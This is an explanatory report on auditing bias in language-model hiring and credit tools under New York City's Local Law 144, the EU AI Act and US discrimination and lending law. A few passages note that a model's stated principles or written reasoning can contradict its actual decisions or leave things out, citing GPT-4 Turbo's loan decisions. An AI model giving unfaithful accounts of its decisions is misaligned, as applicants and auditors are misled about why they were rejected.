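*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each group when a tool selects people or sorts them into classes. The groups are two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, for a total of 23 ratios. Including the combinations is a strength of the rule, because a comparison by race alone would have missed most of the differences that An and colleagues found.

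Impact ratios are unreliable for small groups. In an example from the rule, a tool assesses 2,571 applicants and selects 7 of the 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's numbers.

The law requires the calculation but sets no pass mark. In another of the rule's examples, a tool that scores "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer that published those figures would have met the audit requirement. According to the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on an audit's results, although federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on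 Human Rights.

The law doesn't require auditors to test for bias by age or disability, so an audit that met every requirement could miss the penalty for disabled candidates that Wang and colleagues measured in post-trained models. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the law's narrow focus on race and sex partly to industry lobbying.

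### An equal ratio and an unequal shortlist

Many tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the rule replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample:

$$\text{scoring rate}_g = \frac{\text{number in group } g \text{ scoring above the overall median}}{\text{number in group } g}$$

The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. DCWP's first draft, from September 2022, compared average scores instead. That would have been a poor measure, because the ratio of two averages depends on the scoring scale. If men averaged 85 points and women 70, the ratio would have been 0.82, which looks acceptable, even if hardly any women scored high enough for an interview.

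The median has a different weakness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 91 to 100 | 15 | 5 |
| 71 to 90 | 35 | 45 |
| 70 or below | 50 | 50 |

Half of all applicants score above 70, so the median lies just above it. Fifty men and fifty women are in the upper half:

$$\text{impact ratio in the audit} = \frac{50/100}{50/100} = 1.0$$

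The 20 people who get an interview are 15 men and 5 women:

$$\text{impact ratio for interviews} = \frac{5/100}{15/100} \approx 0.33$$

The employer can publish a perfect ratio and still interview three times as many men as women. If the tool itself had picked the top 20, the auditor would have had to use the actual selection rates and report a ratio of 0.33. So the published figure can depend on whether the software or the recruiter applies the cut-off.

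In a January 2023 comment listed on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page, the auditing firm Holistic AI warned the department that scores with two separate peaks could make the measure misleading. Gerchick and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cut-off because employers set their own thresholds, and recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. Gaebler and colleagues' results support this recommendation, since GPT-3.5's ratings favoured different racial groups at different cut-offs.

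Language models add a further complication because they often give many people the same score. If a model rates applicants from 1 to 5 and more than half of them get a 5, the median is 5 and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, so the impact ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

### Would a paired audit or a model's statements count?

An auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real applicants or employees. These may come from several employers, but an employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs, so a pooled audit can easily miss disparities in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found such disparities at pymetrics, whose tool passed the four-fifths rule overall but fell well short of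 it for some positions.

Test data, which the rules define as anything other than historical data, is a fallback for when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* gives three examples:

- An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on other employers' records or on test data.
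- An employment agency with six months of records, too few to analyse alone, may add them to a pool or rely on test data.
- An employer with three years of sufficient records may not rely on test data.

DCWP has not defined "statistically significant", so auditors decide what qualifies. It also forbids auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, for example by using software that guesses from names. An employer whose applicants mostly decline to state their race may therefore have thousands of records and still need test data.

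A paired audit uses applications that the auditor wrote or edited, so its results are test data. It could apparently satisfy the law for a new tool, because DCWP sets no requirements for how auditors produce test data. But the auditor would have to report selection rates and impact ratios for all the required categories, not just a decision gap and a count of discordant pairs. Once an employer has sufficient historical data, a paired audit can only supplement the required one.

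The required format would also leave out much of what a paired audit can show. Gao and colleagues found a clear racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, but it would appear only as an impact ratio of 0.98. An employer could also report the discordant pairs, since the rules set only a minimum, but has little reason to.

Under the law, a model's statement that it ignores race would not count, nor would its written reasoning or internal representations, because the audit measures outcomes for groups of applicants. This is sensible, since a model's decisions can contradict its statements, as GPT-4 Turbo's loan decisions did.

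The notice to applicants must list the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool will use. If the tool is a language model, an employer might copy the criteria from the prompt or ask the model what it considers. Either list could leave out something that affects the decision, such as an applicant's name or college.

### Publication, notice and penalties

Before using a tool, an employer must post the date of its latest audit and a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. The summary must include the source of the data, along with the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio for every category. It must also include the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must keep the summary online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

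Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, but a general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The employer doesn't have to provide an alternative unless another law requires one, as it might for a disabled applicant.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify an applicant.

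### How many employers publish an audit

In late 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Through this search and a follow-up survey of the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the figures may not apply to warehouses or restaurants.

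The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer that uses such tools elsewhere had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

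Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because the law does not protect them if a published ratio is used as evidence in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues estimate the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. In related interviews, several auditors reported clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Interviewees also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. The interview evidence is hearsay, but it fits the published figures, which could look this favorable if employers withheld bad results.

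### What the published audits contain

By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, because it counts whole audits. An audit can contain 23 or more ratios, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

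Missing data is a more serious problem than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several there were far more such applicants than applicants with known details. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the most extreme selection rates that a group could have. If the tool selected $s$ of the $n$ known members of a group, and $x$ further applicants are unknown, the group's true rate lies between

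$$\frac{s}{n + x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{s + x}{n + x}$$

A group's selection rate is lowest if all the applicants of unknown race belong to that group and the tool rejected every one of them. If the tool selected 50 of 100 Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, the published ratio would be 0.83. With another 50 applicants of unknown race, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 50 out of 150, making the ratio 0.56.

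On that assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

About 16% of the reports relied on test data, which caused different problems. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores will show no bias whatever the tool does with real résumés. Another used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Under the city's guidance, the summary only has to explain how the auditor obtained or developed the data.

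Many reports also left out basic facts or contained errors. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find the type of job. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group. Several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appeared to have published some identical results. The pooling rules may permit this, but a reader can't tell how much of the data came from each employer.

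None of this evidence can show whether the law has reduced discrimination. Nobody has comparable figures from before it took effect, and the published audits come from employers that chose to publish.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

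The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for more than one. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the review could not find employers that had failed to publish a required one.

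DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and its complaint system didn't work well. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a better hotline, applicants who never received a notice would have had trouble complaining, because they might not have known that software rejected them.

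The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations in the Comptroller's report. DLA Piper tells employers to expect stricter enforcement. That may be right for employers that publish a flawed audit, but those that publish nothing face little risk because of what the department declined to do.

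### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in January 2026. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described a department much more willing to sue. For example, it had sued a delivery company over couriers' pay and won more than $2.2 million in civil penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. The law firm's examples concern fees, subscriptions and wages, not Local Law 144. They show that the department has become more aggressive in general, but that is only weak evidence that it now examines hiring tools more closely.

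New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires the city's technology department to study how automated employment decision tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them. It does not change the audit requirements. The report is due within three months of the study's completion, but the law sets no deadline for completing the study.

The 2023 audit rules, including the comparison with the median score, are still the ones to follow, because there is no official text of an amendment. Some websites report that the city amended the rules in June 2026, but in late July the city's page for the rule still listed the version that took effect in July 2023 and showed no amendment. In late August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page also described the original requirements. That page is not conclusive, because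 the department evidently doesn't update it often. It still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

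## What does the EU AI Act require of hiring and credit models?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies most AI that selects job applicants or scores borrowers as "high-risk". From December 2027, companies that build or use such systems will have to look for bias, keep records and arrange human oversight. The Act leaves them to choose a measure of bias and decide how much is acceptable.

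### When the duties start

The duties for hiring and credit models were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national supervisors that companies needed were late. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and took effect on 27 July 2026.

If a system is on the market before that date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling the unchanged design to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The omnibus leaves open whether replacing the language model inside a screening tool is a significant change. It probably should be, because two models can treat the same applicants differently, but a vendor that wants to avoid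 the duties has reason to argue otherwise.

### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4 covers AI for recruiting and selecting people, including tools that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers AI for decisions about existing workers, such as promotion and dismissal. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, unless it is used to detect financial fraud.

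The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of high-risk tools. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it. So is a tool that searches online platforms for potential candidates, which New York's law doesn't cover.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not classify lending systems that assess only companies as high-risk, even when the lender also checks an owner who backs the company's loan. The Commission published the draft in May and does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

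A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk category if it does only one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment without making one.

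None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or finances. A language model that judges applicants will therefore rarely qualify for one. A model that copies degrees and dates from CVs into a database can qualify, according to the Commission's examples, but one that writes a summary calling someone a strong candidate probably can't, because it evaluates the individual. A lender also can't avoid the duties by dividing the work between several models, since the draft guidelines treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

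The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### Who is responsible for a screener built on a general-purpose model?

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses the system in its work is the deployer. When an employer buys a finished screening tool, the vendor is normally the provider and the employer is the deployer.

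An employer that builds its own screener on a model such as GPT or Claude is usually both its provider and its deployer. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. An HR department that regularly pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking could therefore take on a provider's duties without writing any software.

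Such an employer can't see how the model's developer trained or tested it, so it needs the developer's help. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on information and technical access, and the omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. But a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its chatbot doesn't have to help a company that turns the chatbot into a screener.

DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft guidelines to mean that a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough to rule out those uses if the developer advertises the product to recruiters. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that if a product's broad purpose includes even one high-risk use, the whole system is high-risk. The developer could then itself be the provider of a high-risk system.

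Responsibility is harder to assign when an employer customises a vendor's tool. Karvonen and Marks found that adding a company description to the prompt could turn a negligible racial gap into a large one. If the vendor planned for customers to add such text, the employer probably doesn't become a provider by adding it, and the vendor should have tested the tool with realistic descriptions.

### What the duties say about bias

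The table lists the main duties that bear on bias and the channel of evidence each one reaches.

| Duty | What it requires | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify risks to fundamental rights and test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Task outputs |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Examine training, validation and test data for bias, and correct it | None directly |
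| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically while the system runs | Task outputs, and written reasoning if the provider logs it |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to interpret, overrule and stop the system | Task outputs, and written reasoning if reviewers see it |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level and declare it | Task outputs |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Task outputs |

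None of these duties requires a provider to ask a model about its principles or examine its internal representations. They also do not set a metric or threshold for bias, whereas New York's law at least specifies the calculation.

Whether a model passes can depend on which metric the provider chooses. A provider that chose the four-fifths rule as its threshold in advance could report that even GPT-3.5-turbo passes comfortably, despite the racial gap that Gao and colleagues found. The technical documentation must describe the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", so an authority could at least see and challenge that choice.

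The Act's data governance rules are hard to apply to general-purpose models because an employer can't examine the text that OpenAI or Anthropic used for training. When a system is developed without training a model, the rules cover only the data used to test the system. An employer that only writes a prompt might rely on this exception, though it isn't clear that it applies when another company trained the model. An employer that trains the model further on its own past hiring decisions would have to examine those decisions for bias.

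The Act requires providers to design the system so that human reviewers can remain aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to test whether reviewers correct a biased model. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, people mostly failed to correct it.

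Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Auditors could use these logs to check whether a tool's decisions change after a model update. If discrimination by the system breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights, it can count as a "serious incident", which the provider must report to the authorities.

### When may an auditor use data on ethnicity?

An auditor can't detect a gap between ethnic groups from the logs without knowing or estimating each applicant's ethnicity. EU data-protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extended that exception to deployers, such as employers, who may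 use it but don't have to.

The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, isn't adequate for the purpose. An auditor who wants to study ethnicity should therefore start with invented applicants, as in a paired audit. A paired audit can't detect disparate impact, so there will often be a good argument for using real data as well. New York's rules reverse this order and put real data first.

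The company must restrict access to the sensitive data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and not let "other parties" access them. The last condition protects applicants but could make it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

### Who checks that a system complies?

The provider of a hiring or credit model checks its own system and paperwork against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system in the EU database. Among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor.

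Technical standards are supposed to make this self-assessment more precise. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that by 21 October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, including the one on managing bias. Until the bias standard is published, a provider has no officially recognised method for showing that its bias testing is adequate. Even then, the standard may prescribe a process rather than a maximum gap between groups.

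National authorities can investigate after a system is on the market. The EU's AI Office takes over when the same company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Exceptions include certain systems from financial institutions. Breaches of the main provider and deployer duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

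Critics objected to self-assessment from the start. In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data-protection authorities argued that an outside body should generally assess high-risk systems before release. Under self-assessment, the vendor chooses the test and has a commercial interest in passing it.

According to the Act's preamble, the EU limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with these risks. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's demands on high-risk systems are already excessive and that the omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real. A compulsory outside audit would add to those demands.

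New York's experience suggests that independent audits aren't enough, but researchers could discover the audit based on random scores because the law made employers publish a summary. In the EU, providers must give the full test reports to authorities on request but don't have to publish them. They must upload their instructions for use to the public database, including the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", so how much outsiders can check will depend heavily on how providers and authorities interpret that phrase.

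### Why lenders have an extra duty

Before using a credit-scoring system, a lender must carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The assessment must describe how the lender will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong. The lender must send the results to the supervising authority. Most private employers don't have to do this, but public bodies and private companies that provide public services do.

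The Act groups credit scoring with essential services because a score can affect access to housing, electricity and telephone contracts as well as loans. That explains why lenders must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but not why employers are left out, since losing a job opportunity can be just as serious. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring the assessment for nearly all high-risk uses, including hiring, but the final negotiations narrowed the requirement. Leaving employers out looks more like a political compromise than a judgement that hiring is less risky.

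The assessment doesn't require the lender to measure a decision gap. The omnibus also lets lenders reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law may already require. Private employers must still tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants probably can't use this right before December 2027, because the omnibus postponed the definition of "high-risk" on which the article depends, though it didn't postpone the article by name.

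An employer might be tempted to forward the model's own written reasoning, which could be misleading because it may be incomplete.

Data-protection law already provides a similar right, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened it for credit scoring. In the SCHUFA case (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency calculated the probability that she would repay. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law allows such decisions only in limited circumstances, and generally with safeguards such as human review. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose score largely determines which applicants an employer interviews.

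In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, and the company could not refuse simply by citing trade secrets, because an authority or court must weigh those against the customer's rights.

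The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender might tell an applicant that another €300 of monthly income would have led to approval. An auditor can test that claim by running the application again with the higher income, but can't test a model's written reasoning this way. The auditor would need a separate test to find out whether a different name would also have led to approval.

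### What equality law adds

EU equality law already applies to hiring and lending decisions, whether a person or a model makes them. Its categories of direct and indirect discrimination roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. An employer or lender can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages a group only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Neither kind of discrimination requires proof of intent, so a model's stated commitment to equality would be no defence.

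EU law has no four-fifths rule. In the Seymour-Smith case (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British requirement of two years' employment, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said this gap did not seem large enough on its own to suggest sex discrimination, but that a smaller gap could be if it persisted for a long time. A two-point gap in a screening tool's selection rates might therefore matter legally if it appeared year after year.

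A Finnish case from 2018 shows how equality law can apply to a credit model. The lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit based on a statistical score that used sex, first language, age and place of residence, among other factors. Using the same logic as a paired audit, Finland's equality tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine.

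EU directives forbid discrimination by race or sex in both hiring and lending, but the general directive on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation covers only employment. New consumer-credit rules, due to apply from 20 November 2026, extend protection on those grounds to many consumer loans but not to mortgages. National law would therefore largely determine whether it is illegal to treat older mortgage applicants worse, as Bowen and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo did.

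A rejected applicant's main obstacle is getting evidence of discrimination. Once applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or lender has to prove there was none. But the Court of Justice ruled in the Meister case (2012) that a rejected applicant has no automatic right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a complete refusal to provide information can count against the employer. The AI Act could help because it lets public bodies that enforce equality law request a system's documentation through the supervising authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary.

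## What do US discrimination and credit laws require?

Two federal laws cover most hiring and lending decisions in the US. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending on those grounds and others, including age. Both laws hold the employer or lender responsible for its decisions, whether a person or a language model makes them, but neither mentions AI or requires anyone to test a model. Since 2025, several federal agencies have stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact, while some states have strengthened theirs.

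### When changing the name changes the decision

Title VII forbids employers from rejecting someone "because of" race or sex. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court said the way to test for such a cause is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which is what a paired audit does.

This test could matter for applicants like those in Gao and colleagues' study, where GPT-3.5-turbo rejected roughly 2,400 candidates with Black names but advanced 953 of them (about four in ten) under the White name. Race may not explain all of those cases, but a real applicant in that position could have a claim even though the model easily passes the four-fifths rule. Title VII protects individuals, so a good ratio for the whole group doesn't defeat a claim of disparate treatment.

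A disparate-treatment claim also requires intent, which a paired audit can't show. An employer that bought a screening tool in good faith may not know that names affect its results. Ignorance becomes a much weaker defence if the employer keeps using the tool after an audit reveals the problem. The model's statement that it ignores race is weak evidence of the employer's intent, and it doesn't remove a difference in the decisions.

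### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The employer had required a high-school diploma or a passing test score for jobs that needed neither, and the requirements excluded more Black workers. Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
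2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose an employer's prompt tells a language model to reject anyone with an employment gap of more than a year. The model recommends 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The women's lawyers rerun the same applications without that line, and the model recommends 510 men and 490 women, a ratio of 0.96. The rerun is good evidence for the first step because it isolates the practice that caused the difference. Deleting the line is also a possible alternative practice for the third step, since the employer could do it at almost no expense.

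The lawyers would still have to show that the shorter prompt selects equally good workers. For that they need records of how people with and without gaps performed in the job. Only the employer might have these records, and it won't if it has always rejected people with gaps.

### Gaps in favour of minority applicants

Most recent hiring audits found either no gap or a small one in favour of women or Black applicants. Title VII forbids gaps in that direction too. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), a heterosexual woman alleged that her employer denied her a promotion, then demoted her, and gave both jobs to gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required extra evidence when members of a majority group claimed discrimination. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, because Title VII gives every individual the same protection.

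Discrimination against majority groups was already illegal before Ames, but the ruling made it easier to prove in courts that had held majority-group plaintiffs to a higher standard. Under one of Karvonen and Marks's prompts, GPT-4o accepted Black applicants at twice the rate of White applicants. An employer couldn't defend that result by pointing out that human employers have usually discriminated against Black applicants.

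The ruling concerned only disparate treatment. The Justice Department argues that the same reasoning extends to disparate impact, and Griggs itself referred to preferences for any group, "minority or majority".

### What federal agencies no longer enforce

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they impose liability for disparate impact, as Hall describes in *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal funds. That change doesn't alter Title VII, which covers employers whether or not they receive federal money.

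The main argument against disparate-impact liability in hiring came in June 2026, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so if unequal results are enough for liability, employers will choose people by race to avoid being sued. Because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the office reasons, the government can't push employers to do so either. It concludes that disparate impact can be used only to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

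This reading makes each step of a claim harder for the applicant. The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the difference. The employer then only has to show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful", and hiring requirements count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Even a poor screening model might pass this test, because reading résumés plausibly helps an employer choose staff. Any alternative must serve the employer equally well, including on cost, and fails if its effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

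Former leaders of the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, published a rebuttal in July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive, and that the office offers no evidence that employers feel pressure to make decisions based on race. They also object that the office relies heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Griggs is an even bigger problem for the office's reading, because the Supreme Court ruled against the employer although the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office acknowledges this and replies that the risk of intentional discrimination in Griggs was serious.

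The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Courts can ignore it, and applicants can still sue. But applicants have lost the EEOC's support, which matters because the agency can investigate an employer's software before anyone has enough evidence for a lawsuit. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under a different statute.

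The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reports that the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep their own interpretations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review in October. Withdrawing the guidelines wouldn't remove disparate impact from Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute. It also wouldn't change New York City's audit law, which sets no passing score.

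### Is it risky to fix a gap?

An employer that finds a racial gap and changes its model could face a claim from people who did better under the old one. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had outperformed others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, treating even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the office's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing.

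The legal risk of replacing a model should depend on what the test found. An employer that replaces a model because its impact ratio is 0.75 is responding to a difference in outcomes by race. If it replaces the model because the same résumé fares worse under the name Jamal, it is stopping a tool from using race, which disparate-treatment law already requires. A correction that made the tool favour the name Jamal would be a new violation, so the employer has to repeat the audit afterwards.

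### Disparate impact in credit

From 1977, the main regulation under ECOA stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be illegal because of its effects. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The change made little immediate difference to supervision because, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

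Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The rule matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. If a language model marked down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, as three of the four models tested by Agarwal and colleagues did, a mortgage applicant could challenge the effect under federal housing law. A car-loan applicant would have to persuade a court that ECOA covers disparate impact despite the new rule, prove intentional discrimination, or rely on state law.

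It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, so they could reject the new rule, just as they could have rejected the old one.

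The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

### What must a lender tell a rejected borrower?

ECOA also requires a lender that rejects an application to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's changes left this duty in place, and it bears directly on a model's written reasoning. The reasons given to the applicant must be specific, so "you did not reach our qualifying score" isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, they must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a main factor just because the applicant would find it puzzling.

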